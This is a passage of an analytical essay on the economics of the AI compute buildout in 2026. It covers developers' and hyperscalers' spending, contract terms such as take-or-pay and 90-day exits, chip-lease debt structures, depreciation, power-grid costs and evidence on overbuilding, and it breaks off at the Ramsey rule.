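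In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was now telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. This lowers the average by roughly a third, from $175 billion a year to about $120 billion. The total fell by more than half, partly because the new figure covers a shorter period.

Some of the announced money was never certain. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but in December its finance chief told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement. Such an announcement lets a developer claim a place in the queue before it takes on the full obligation. OpenAI also shares the $500 billion cost of its Stargate project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, so adding Stargate to the other announcements would probably count some data centres twice.

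The largest buyers pay for most of their data centres with money from their established businesses. In late 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected their capital expenditure for that year to total about $380 billion, counting Microsoft's financial year to June 2026. They repeatedly raised their spending plans for 2026. The February figures below come from Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026), the April figures from Business Standard and Financial Express, and the October figures from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

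| Planned for 2026 | February | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | – | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | up to $185bn | $180–190bn | up to $205bn |
| Microsoft | – | – | about $170bn |
| Meta | up to $135bn | $125–145bn | up to $145bn |
| All four | – | up to $725bn | up to about $740bn |

Higher spending does not always buy more compute. Part of Meta's April increase covered higher component prices, and part of Alphabet's covered buying another company, Intersect.

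The cloud companies could also justify their spending with customer contracts. In April, Google's cloud business had a backlog of more than $460 billion in services that customers had agreed to buy but Google had not yet delivered, nearly double the figure three months earlier. A cloud company with such a backlog can rely on its customers' forecasts to decide how much to build, without making its own. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft will help to pay for these companies' data centres, so adding its $901 billion to their capital expenditure would count some chips twice.

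### Do the forecasts explain the spending?

Executives tailor the reasons they give in public to their audience. Zuckerberg was speaking to shareholders who worried about his spending, and the promise of a fallback use could reassure them. In the week that newspapers reported on Anthropic's plans to sell shares, Amodei contrasted the company's care with the behavior of rivals he described as "YOLOing", or betting everything. Microsoft had lost a large share of OpenAI's business to Oracle, so Nadella had a reason to describe the loss as a choice.

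The prospectus is somewhat better evidence than a podcast, because investors can sue a company over misleading statements in it. But a company selling shares has a reason to emphasise that customers want more than it can supply. The contracts are the strongest evidence, since Anthropic has to pay for most of them whatever it believes, but they don't show why it signed them.

Executives' AI forecasts also match their companies' spending poorly. Amodei had the earliest forecast of the three and was the most worried about buying too much. Nadella expected slow economic change, but Microsoft still planned to spend about $170 billion in 2026. During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its AGI forecast about two to four years later while the four largest companies raised their budgets, though their executives may have paid no attention to that forecast.

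Meta and Microsoft make the fairest comparison because both could pay for much of their building from large profits. Meta's upper limit for spending in 2026 is about 64% of its annualised first-quarter revenue, compared with about 51% for Microsoft. We would expect this gap if Zuckerberg gave more weight to early dates for superintelligence. But Meta was also trying to catch up with better AI developers, while Microsoft had started building earlier and could rent capacity from others. Either difference could explain the gap even if the two companies agreed about when superintelligence will arrive.

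Spending and sales can also influence forecasts. A chief executive who has ordered $100 billion of chips has a motive to predict that AI will soon need them, and rapid sales growth can make an early date seem more plausible. At Anthropic, revenue, funding and compute all grew within the same few months. To isolate a forecast's effect on compute purchases, a researcher would need a company whose leaders changed their expected date while its sales and access to funding stayed the same.

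## Who pays if the expected demand comes late?

If customers arrive two years later than planned, the contracts determine who pays for the chips, buildings and power plants that were ready on time. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion, for example, include payments it cannot avoid and others it can stop with three months' notice.

Suppose an AI developer agrees to rent capacity for $10 billion a year from the start of 2028, but the demand it expected doesn't arrive until the start of 2030. The table shows who bears the $20 billion of rent for the two idle years.

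| Terms of the contract | Developer's loss | Supplier's lost rent |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay | $20bn | none |
| Either side can leave on 90 days' notice | $2.5bn | $17.5bn |
| Payment on delivery, capacity ready on time | $20bn | none |
| Payment on delivery, capacity also two years late | none | $20bn |
| Take-or-pay, but other users will pay 40% of the rent | $12bn | none |

Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is a take-or-pay contract. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and pay Amazon the difference if it spends less, according to Mint's *Explained*. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Because the minimum applies to the whole decade and not to each year, Anthropic has some room to delay spending if demand comes late. For example, it could buy nothing for two years and still reach the total by spending $13.75 billion a year in the other eight,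 instead of $11 billion in all ten.

A take-or-pay contract protects a supplier only as long as the buyer can pay. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes an investor who thinks infrastructure suppliers will earn the most certain returns from AI, but also notes that these suppliers must first build or buy the capacity.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, are much easier to leave. Neither side can cancel until the initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either can end the relevant agreement with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the amended prospectus of 10 November kept these terms, and calculates that the contracts could end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest. Infobae knew of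 no cancellation notice by mid-November.

Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, so a notice period would cost it about $9 billion. Two idle years without an exit clause would cost it about $74 billion. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose that rent and have to find another use for the chips. Its prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, mentions both its own AI and other customers. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

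The clause also lets SpaceX leave, so if demand for AI comes early and rents rise, SpaceX can take the chips back and use them itself or charge someone else more. Anthropic is therefore well protected if demand comes late but could lose the capacity when it is most valuable. Its position is roughly the reverse under its contracts with Amazon and Google.

A developer that pays for computing capacity on delivery doesn't pay while construction is delayed, but it must pay for delivered capacity even if demand comes late. The cloud company Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, according to Tom's Hardware. Another supplier, Lambda, has a $41.3 billion contract, and either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time. If both suppliers deliver on schedule, Anthropic owes them the money even if its own customers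 don't come.

A developer can reduce its loss by renting spare capacity to others, if its contract allows this. But if the whole industry has built too early, that capacity may bring in less than 40% of the original rent.

### How much of Anthropic's spending is locked in?

About 80% of the $518 billion in Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus, or roughly $414 billion, was locked in, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The 80% figure does not apply to the later, larger totals.

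Tom's Hardware lists about $800 billion of deals from the public prospectus, which allows a rough update. Anthropic's leases through Broadcom and its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $431 billion, or about 54%. Adding Nscale, Lambda and the chip maker AMD, whose contracts Anthropic can leave only in limited cases, raises the share to about two-thirds. SpaceX makes up another 15%. The rest is for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031, for which the list gives no exit terms. Much of the increase since the draft was therefore in contracts that allow an exit or have conditions attached.

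### The lease of Google's chips

Anthropic's largest single obligation is to rent tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs with help from Broadcom. The first of these leases, which Apollo (2026) announced in June with Broadcom and the investment firm Blackstone, covers more than one gigawatt of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the deal works.

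Anthropic promised to rent the chips for five years. A company created for the deal borrows $34.5 billion against that promise, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. It uses the rent to repay the debt with interest. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend much more than the equipment has cost. The racks serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying.

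Lenders chose among three kinds of debt. The safest, $6 billion of A1 notes, pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The $24 billion of A2 notes pay 5.75%, and the $4.5 billion of B notes pay 8.5% because their holders are repaid last. A unit of Apollo also put in $800 million of equity and is in effect the owner of the new company, according to Communications Today.

Broadcom backs the A1 and A2 notes but not the B notes. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then pays the A1 and A2 holders whatever they are still owed. Broadcom could lose at most $29 billion, according to its quarterly report (Broadcom (2026)). That exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent.

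A two-year delay in demand would hurt Anthropic's shareholders first, because Anthropic owes the rent whether or not the chips are in use. The rent is roughly $8 billion a year if it repays all the debt in equal yearly payments at an average interest rate of about 6%. The lenders are at risk only if Anthropic stops paying.

Suppose Anthropic defaults after two years, when it has repaid 40% of each kind of debt. The A1 and A2 holders are then owed $18 billion and the B holders $2.7 billion. The outcome depends on what the used racks sell for.

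| Racks sell for | Share of original price | Broadcom pays | B holders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21bn | 60% | nothing | nothing |
| $12.6bn | 36% | $5.4bn | $2.7bn |
| $3.5bn | 10% | $14.5bn | $2.7bn |

The second row describes chips that lose 40% of their value each year. In all three cases the A1 and A2 holders are repaid in full, so they depend more on Broadcom's finances than on when advanced AI arrives. The B holders depend more directly on Anthropic. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, found no resale value for the chips in the other participants' filings, although Broadcom's real exposure depends on that value.

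The interest rates roughly indicate how likely the lenders thought a default was. If B holders expected to lose everything in a default and A2 holders expected to lose nothing, the extra 2.75 percentage points of interest would compensate B holders for about a 2.5% chance of default each year, or 12% over five years. B holders probably also wanted a reward for taking risk, which would make their estimate lower. If they expected to recover some of their money, their estimate would be higher.

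Broadcom's support covers less of the debt in October's $63 billion deal for more chips than it did in June, when Broadcom backed about 87%. UA.News reports that after a default, Broadcom would pay the difference between the chips' sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If the chips sold for 40% of that debt, Broadcom would pay 32.5% and the lenders would lose the remaining 27.5%. Either lenders had become willing to take more of the risk, or Broadcom had become less willing to take it for them.

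Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, through notes that Broadcom could later convert into Anthropic shares. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic's revenue misses agreed targets. On the full amount, slow growth would cost Anthropic another $1.7 billion a year, and Broadcom could convert the notes at a 15% discount to the market price. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could make much of the lease due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it. The loan would help Anthropic through a mild delay in demand but might not be available in a severe one.

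Anthropic has a large cushion for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, and IBTimes UK reports that it raised about $81.3 billion more in its share sale. Its five largest deals will eventually cost $103 billion a year. If revenue stalled at the third-quarter rate of $67 billion a year, it would fall $36 billion a year short of that, before staff and other costs. Anthropic could cover the shortfall for two years if it still had most of the money when the stall began. A fall in revenue, or a stall after it had spent the money, would be far more dangerous.

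The buildings have separate financing. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion, according to Epoch AI, and will lease their data centres to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner in New York State, Fluidstack starts paying rent only as the developer, TeraWulf, hands over finished buildings. Google then supports the rent if Fluidstack stops paying. The first lease on those buildings lasts ten years, twice as long as the lease on the first chips, so someone has to find a use for the space after the chip lease ends.

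### From company cash to outside lenders

Established cloud companies used to pay for nearly all their data centres out of profits, but their spending has outgrown those profits. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calculates that capital expenditure by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to be more than the companies' combined operating cash flow. The companies are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures and private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market).

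These arrangements let companies build more, but they don't remove the risk of building too early. Van Nieuwerburgh worries that they add debt to individual data centres and make it hard to see who would bear a loss. Many sites also each depend on a single tenant, and nobody knows what specialised buildings and chips will be worth when a lease ends.

His main example is Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of the project to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl, and the resulting joint venture borrowed $27 billion towards a total cost of about $30 billion. If the site's value fell by just over 10%, it would be worth less than the venture's debt.

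According to the March draft of the same paper (Van Nieuwerburgh), Meta will lease the site from 2029 in five successive four-year periods and can leave part or all of it at the end of each one. If it leaves, the owners sell that part, and Meta has to pay any shortfall between the sale price and a guaranteed minimum. If the minimum were $20 billion and the site sold for $12 billion, for example, Meta would pay $8 billion.

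If demand that Meta expected in 2029 came in 2031, the exit option would not help, because Meta could not use it until 2033. Meta would pay for two idle years and then probably want to stay. The option is more useful if advanced AI needs a different kind of building, or comes much later than 2033. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the joint venture pays at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, or over $5 billion in total. Meta covers that extra interest through higher rent, and in return it keeps the debt off its balance sheet and gets a limited right to leave.

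A hyperscaler that needs less capacity than it expected can stop renting from others before it empties its own data centres. The owners of rented sites would lose tenants first, even though the hyperscaler made the forecasting error. The risk is greater for smaller cloud companies with few customers. One of them, CoreWeave, has been borrowing at 14% to 17%, according to *Where Are They Now?* (2026) in PREA Quarterly, a property investors' magazine.

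Investors may also be less diversified than they think. The business school Chicago Booth gives the example of an institution that owns shares in a hyperscaler, part of a data-centre fund, a private loan to a small cloud company and a stake in an insurer that holds infrastructure debt. All four investments depend on demand for AI and the ability of a few companies to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh told Fortune, according to a summary by UA.News, that suppliers' guarantees may make individual loans safer while concentrating risk in the financial system.

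### How long do the chips last?

The cost of a delay also depends on how quickly the chips lose their value. Accountants spread the price of a chip over its expected life. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a 200-megawatt campus with $5.6 billion of computing equipment. That equipment costs $1.87 billion a year if it lasts three years and $0.93 billion a year if it lasts six.

A company that assumes its chips will last six years when they last only three will report higher profits at first and a large loss later, though it has paid the same amount for them either way. In early 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, partly because AI was developing faster.

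An investor also needs a return on the money. The table is for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) prices at about $3 million, and uses a required return of 8% a year. It leaves out the cost of the building, electricity and staff.

| Yearly income needed per rack | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| To recover the price alone | $1.00m | $0.50m |
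| To earn 8% as well | $1.16m | $0.65m |
| To earn 8% if the first two years bring no income | $3.78m | $1.06m |

A two-year delay in demand raises the annual income needed from a six-year chip by about 60%, but more than triples it for a three-year chip, which has only one year left to earn money. Disagreement about when demand will arrive therefore matters more to investors who expect chips to age quickly.

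At the rental prices of early 2026, an owner with customers could have recovered the cost of a data centre within either lifespan. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimated that this would take about a year, with a wide margin of error. But it used on-demand prices, which may not last and are usually higher than those in long contracts.

Long loans make this more serious. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data centre's useful life may be shorter than its financing if chips change quickly or demand moves elsewhere. Anthropic's five-year TPU leases pose a milder version of this risk. If better chips make the TPUs uneconomic after three years, Anthropic will still owe two more years of rent. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

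### Could owners sell the risk to traders?

A futures contract on compute would let a chip owner fix a price today for computing in a later year. Suppose an owner sells 2029 computing at $2 an hour. If demand comes late and the market price is $1, the trader on the other side pays the owner the $1 difference for each hour sold. If demand comes early and the price is $3, the owner pays the trader $1 an hour.

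Start-ups have begun to build such a market. Silicon Data has published an index of rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip since 2025, and Ornn set out to offer contracts tied to compute prices. Announcing a contract is easy, so trading volume matters more, especially in contracts that expire two or more years ahead. A contract that expires in three months can't protect anyone from a two-year delay. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX alone will cost about $37 billion a year at the full rate, so a market with a few million dollars of open contracts would be too small to hedge even 0.1% of it.

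The index is also a problem because the H100, which came out in 2022, will be seven years old in 2029. By then, its rental price may be a poor guide to the value of the chips developers are using. Long-dated trading would also help forecasters, because it would show what people with money at stake expect compute to be worth.

### Chip factories

Factories and power plants outlast any of these contracts, so their owners have reason to be more careful than a developer with a five-year lease. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a new factory takes it two to three years to build. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about demand, because TSMC was about to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in one year and a mistake would be a disaster. He had spent months asking TSMC's customers, and the cloud companies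 that buy from them, whether the demand was real.

TSMC then expected its revenue from AI chips to grow by somewhat more than 55% a year between 2024 and 2029. At 57% a year, revenue would nearly quadruple in three years. A month later, Amodei described the industry's computing capacity as roughly tripling each year, which would multiply it by about 27 in three years. Revenue and gigawatts of capacity are different measures, and TSMC may have raised its forecast since, but the gap is large enough to suggest that TSMC was planning for slower growth than Amodei described.

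Broadcom appears much bolder, having ordered supplies on roughly the scale of its own sales forecast. It projects AI chip revenue of $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, Business Standard reports. In May 2026 it had $128 billion of unconditional orders with its suppliers, nearly all for those two years. Its chip division spends about 30 cents on production for each dollar of revenue, so the projected sales would require about $105 billion of supplies. The true figure is probably higher, because full racks cost more to produce.

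If demand came two years late, Broadcom would have to take delivery of parts it couldn't yet sell. It might also have to pay the lenders financing Anthropic's racks. Its suppliers would be protected as long as Broadcom could pay.

### Power plants and other electricity users

A utility that builds a substation and power lines for a data centre usually recovers the cost over decades. If the data centre closes early, the utility has to find another large customer, charge its remaining customers more or accept a loss. Many utilities now ask large customers for long contracts with minimum charges, which work much like take-or-pay.

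In 2025, Ohio adopted a rule that requires new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years including a four-year build-up. They also have to show that they can pay, and they owe a fee if they cancel. After the rule took effect, the capacity developers requested fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the original requests were probably speculative, or duplicates of requests made elsewhere. Minimum charges can therefore make a utility's demand forecasts more accurate, as well as protect it when a forecast is wrong.

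A 12-year contract covers only part of the risk. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on equipment that will last 30 years and plans to recover $20 million a year, ignoring interest. A customer that pays 85% of that annual amount for 12 years and then leaves will have paid $204 million. If no other large user replaces it, other customers or the utility's shareholders will have to pay the remaining $396 million. If a million households paid it all, each would pay about $400.

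Anthropic has pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. That would remove much of this risk for other users, but IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic is still working out how to apply the pledge to capacity it leases in existing data centres. In June 2026 the US energy regulator also ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform the way they connect large users.

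Other electricity users can even pay more because of data centres that don't exist yet. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that PJM's independent monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres expected in 2027 and 2028. If those data centres open two years late, households and businesses will already have paid higher prices because of the forecast.

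Late demand hurts power plant owners because it lowers the price of electricity. Crosier and colleagues model the Texas grid, where the price balances supply and demand. In their model, ordinary demand starts at 55 gigawatts and grows by 3% a year, while data-centre demand starts at 8 gigawatts and grows by 6 gigawatts a year. If power companies also add 6 gigawatts a year, the wholesale price after six years is about $34.60 per megawatt-hour. If data-centre demand is two years behind schedule at that point, the price is about $29.50. Every power plant on the grid then earns about 15% less per unit of electricity, and other users pay less.

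Overbuilding reduces what existing power plants earn, even when the data centres arrive on time. In the same example, one more gigawatt of supply lowers the price by about 43 cents. A company that already owns 20 gigawatts would earn about $8,500 an hour less from those plants, a loss equal to a quarter of what the new plant earned. Crosier and colleagues conclude that such a company can do best by stopping building while demand is still growing.

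PJM's July 2026 auction fits that pattern. Its demand forecast had risen by roughly 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centres, but the auction attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply. This doesn't prove that power companies expect slower AI growth, because even a company that fully believed the forecast might not have been able to build in time. New gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, and local opposition and permits delay other plants.

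Slow suppliers constrain optimistic developers more than lenders do. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. A developer can persuade a cautious supplier to expand by paying in advance or guaranteeing a minimum purchase, but it then carries more of the loss if its forecast is wrong. Money helps less when nobody can deliver the equipment sooner. A gas turbine ordered at the end of 2026 will arrive between 2031 and 2033, when the chips installed today will be near the end of their lives.

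## Has the industry built too much compute?

In 2026, customers wanted more compute than was running, so the industry had not yet built too much. It may still have ordered too much, because much of the money it has committed will pay for chips and buildings that arrive between 2027 and the early 2030s.

### What would count as evidence?

Signs of overbuilding would include unused capacity, chip rental prices falling faster than normal aging would explain, companies writing down the value of their equipment, and spending that no forecast held at the time could justify. Excess capacity may not show up as idle chips, because an AI developer can always use them for experiments. Write-downs come late, because a company records one only after it no longer expects to recover the money.

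Idle chips, low rents and write-downs would show that investors had lost money, but a sensible bet can also lose money. In the earlier compute example, building made sense at even odds, although the owner would lose 60 half the time. If the chance of early AI is only 20%, compute that costs 100 is worth 82 on average, so building it is overinvestment even if AI does come early and the owner makes a profit.

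A private loss can also be larger or smaller than the loss to society. Suppose the owner in the late case paid 100 for the compute and sells it for 40 to a company whose customers get 70 worth of service from it. The owner loses 60, but society loses only 30. London Economics International (2025) concluded that losses on power lines would probably fall on utilities' other customers, who did not make the investment.

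The electricity industry has misjudged demand before. In July 1983, a public power agency in Washington State announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) traces the default to an inaccurate forecast of electricity demand. The bonds immediately lost nearly 90% of their value, and some holders were ordinary people saving for retirement.

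### A buildout of 183 gigawatts

In Van Nieuwerburgh's widely quoted estimate of the whole US programme, from a September 2026 draft, companies complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. At about $41 billion per gigawatt, including chips, this requires about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. The US canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecoms booms were all smaller relative to the economy.

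Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate rose from 2.8% of GDP, the earlier figure given by Columbia Business School, where he works, to 3.2% in a later version of his paper. The later version also gives totals of 188 gigawatts and nearly $9 trillion. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, argues that people have mistaken the scenario for a forecast. The scenario shows what would follow from certain assumptions about thousands of existing and planned projects. A forecast would allow for prices, bottlenecks and politics, and give probabilities for several outcomes. Greenstein finds half of the 3.2% plausible.

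Half of 3.2% of GDP would still be a great deal of money, but it would leave little room for spending to grow. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at about $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP. That total is worldwide and includes things like Amazon's warehouses, so the part spent on US data centres is smaller. Even so, an average of 1.6% up to 2032 probably means that US spending soon stops rising as a share of GDP.

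Forecasts of electricity demand have similar problems. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, treats announced capacity only as an indicator of what is planned, because new data centres take years to fill and their peak use is usually well below the stated maximum. Inside Climate News reports, with some disbelief, that BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data-centre demand in 2035 by 83% in six months, to 194 gigawatts, which implies an earlier forecast of about 106 gigawatts. A utility that built for either number would be relying on a forecast that can change greatly within months.

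### Could any forecast justify the spending?

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from the spending to what managers would have to believe. They put the five companies' capital expenditure from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, including an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, for which no company has given formal guidance. Before the boom, the companies had about $620 billion of capital, which lost 25% of its value each year. In the model, the best amount of capital to own rises in proportion to productivity. The spending therefore breaks even if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of

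(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7,

where 0.75 and 1.75 allow for the capital that wears out along the way. Calculated separately for each company, the factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

This is a statement about beliefs, which could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point out that a bubble would produce the same spending, as would a race in which the companies' expected market shares add up to more than 100%.

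A cruder calculation gives the revenue needed to earn a return on the spending. If the five companies had kept spending at their 2022 rate of $155 billion a year, they would have spent $620 billion over the four years, so the boom added about $1,830 billion. Suppose two-thirds of that buys equipment that lasts five years and the rest buys buildings and power supplies that last 25. To earn 8% a year, the owners would need to take in about $363 billion a year on top of electricity and other running costs. If AI developers were the only users and spent 58% of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, their combined revenue would have to be roughly $630 billion a year.

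The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in July 2026. If it grew 4.1-fold a year, the trend the AI Futures Model started from, it would reach $630 billion around November 2027. If it only doubled each year, it would get there in spring 2029, when the chips bought in 2024 would be worn out. The real requirement is lower than $630 billion because the cloud companies also use the new compute for advertising, search and ordinary customers.

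At least one serious revenue forecast supports the spending, so it can be justified on a view held at the time. That standard is easy to meet, and an investor who thought fast growth unlikely could still reasonably call the same spending excessive.

The five companies' capital expenditure also looks alarming, because it is likely to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) had already described a shift from cash flow to debt. Borrowing to build leaves a company less money to survive a delay, though it doesn't prove that the company is building too much.

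The other is the $103 billion a year that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will eventually cost. Tom's Hardware points out that this was more than twice the company's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which was about $46 billion. By the third quarter the ratio had fallen to about 1.5. The ratio compares future bills with present sales, and payments will start low and rise as the capacity arrives. Anthropic does need to keep growing quickly, which is a real risk, but the ratio doesn't show that it has already bought too much.

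### Short of chips in 2026

For most of 2026, customers wanted more compute than they could get. In March, Anthropic began limiting use of its tools at busy times and OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. In April, GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant. AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026) reports that Google told Meta it could not supply as much access to its Gemini models as Meta wanted to buy. Google was itself paying SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips.

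Chip rental prices also rose. By the autumn, renting an Nvidia H200 cost 160% more than in January, and renting the newer B200 cost 120% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The four-year-old H100 was up 35%, and even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent. Every chip in the sample rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its value had declined steadily over six years.

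The figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and it took them from Ornn, which wants to sell contracts on compute prices, so neither source is neutral. Price levels are also harder to measure than price changes. In mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An owner who rents out a chip 80% of the time at the lower price earns about $19,200 a year, while one who charges the higher price and rents it out 50% of the time earns about $15,500. Still, the price of these four-year-old chips rose, whereas a glut would have lowered it.

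The shortage doesn't mean that AI shares are worth their price. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia distinguishes demand for chips from the behaviour of the stock market. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in the autumn, when shares in debt-heavy cloud companies fell sharply while chip rents were high.

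A chip can also be in use without generating revenue, and Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and other internal work. Revenue per dollar of compute is a better test than utilisation because it includes the cost of research chips. Anthropic's rose from $0.40 to $2.08 in five quarters. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

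Some of that improvement came from the shortage itself, because demand jumped while Anthropic's supply of compute was fixed. Revenue per dollar of compute has since started to fall. It was about $1.72 in the third quarter, when compute cost 58% of revenue. Anthropic has warned investors that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

### Why the shortage may not last until 2029

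In 2024 and 2025, companies ordered most of the compute they used in 2026, so the shortage mainly shows that those orders were too small. It is much weaker evidence about whether capacity due in 2029 will match demand.

Suppose customers want 120 units of compute today and only 100 exist. If suppliers triple capacity to 300 units over the three years to 2029, demand must grow by more than about 36% a year for a shortage to remain. At 50% a year, demand reaches 405 units and the shortage gets worse. At 25%, demand nearly doubles to 234 units, but 22% of capacity is idle. If capacity instead tripled every year, as Amodei estimated, demand would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year to keep up.

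Chip shortages and construction delays make a glut less likely, at least for a while. According to AI Central, TSMC's capacity for packaging AI chips with their memory is sold out through the end of 2026, and delivery times run into 2027. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of US data-centre projects in 2025, by one count cited in Hindustan Times. An analyst at SemiAnalysis told the newspaper that there weren't enough chips to fill the data centres then under construction. An empty data centre in 2027 could therefore reflect a shortage of chips rather than weak demand.

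This protection weakens when suppliers respond to high prices. The makers of chips, networking gear and cooling equipment had been investing too little, so they have a reason to expand now. If they all expand at once, much of the new supply will arrive together, as new offices did in the property cycles Grenadier described. Futures prices for compute in 2029 would be better evidence than today's rents, but that market barely exists yet.

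### Railways, fibre and used chips

People who defend heavy spending on AI often compare it with railways and the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, which turned out to be useful even though their builders lost fortunes. The comparison with railways depends on how long the asset lasts. Track and embankments stay useful for decades with maintenance. By 1894, companies with about a quarter of US railway mileage were in receivership, but traffic had many years to grow enough to use their lines.

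A railway built ten years too early could still be used once passengers came, but an AI data centre will lose most of its value in that time. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment. After ten years the original chips will be worth roughly nothing. If the buildings and power supply last 30 years and lose value evenly, about $1.7 billion will be left, or 21% of the original price.

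When the owners of infrastructure fail, its later users can still benefit, as they did with fibre-optic cables. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under several oceans, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Nearly two years later, a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million and kept the network running. The new owner could charge prices too low to have repaid the original investors, so part of the investors' loss became a gain for internet companies and their users.

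If AI developers fail, the obvious buyers for their chips are surviving developers and cloud companies. These buyers would have to start using the chips within a few years, and Google's TPUs would attract fewer buyers than Nvidia's chips. The social loss would probably still be smaller than the private loss, but the difference would be smaller than it was with fibre.

### What do markets believe about AI?

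Government bonds can indicate whether investors expect transformative AI, without relying on predictions about any particular company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect such AI soon.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save for that date and more reason to borrow against it. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then has no reason to save at all. In both cases borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract the savings that remain. The simplest version of the theory is the Ramsey rule:

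*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

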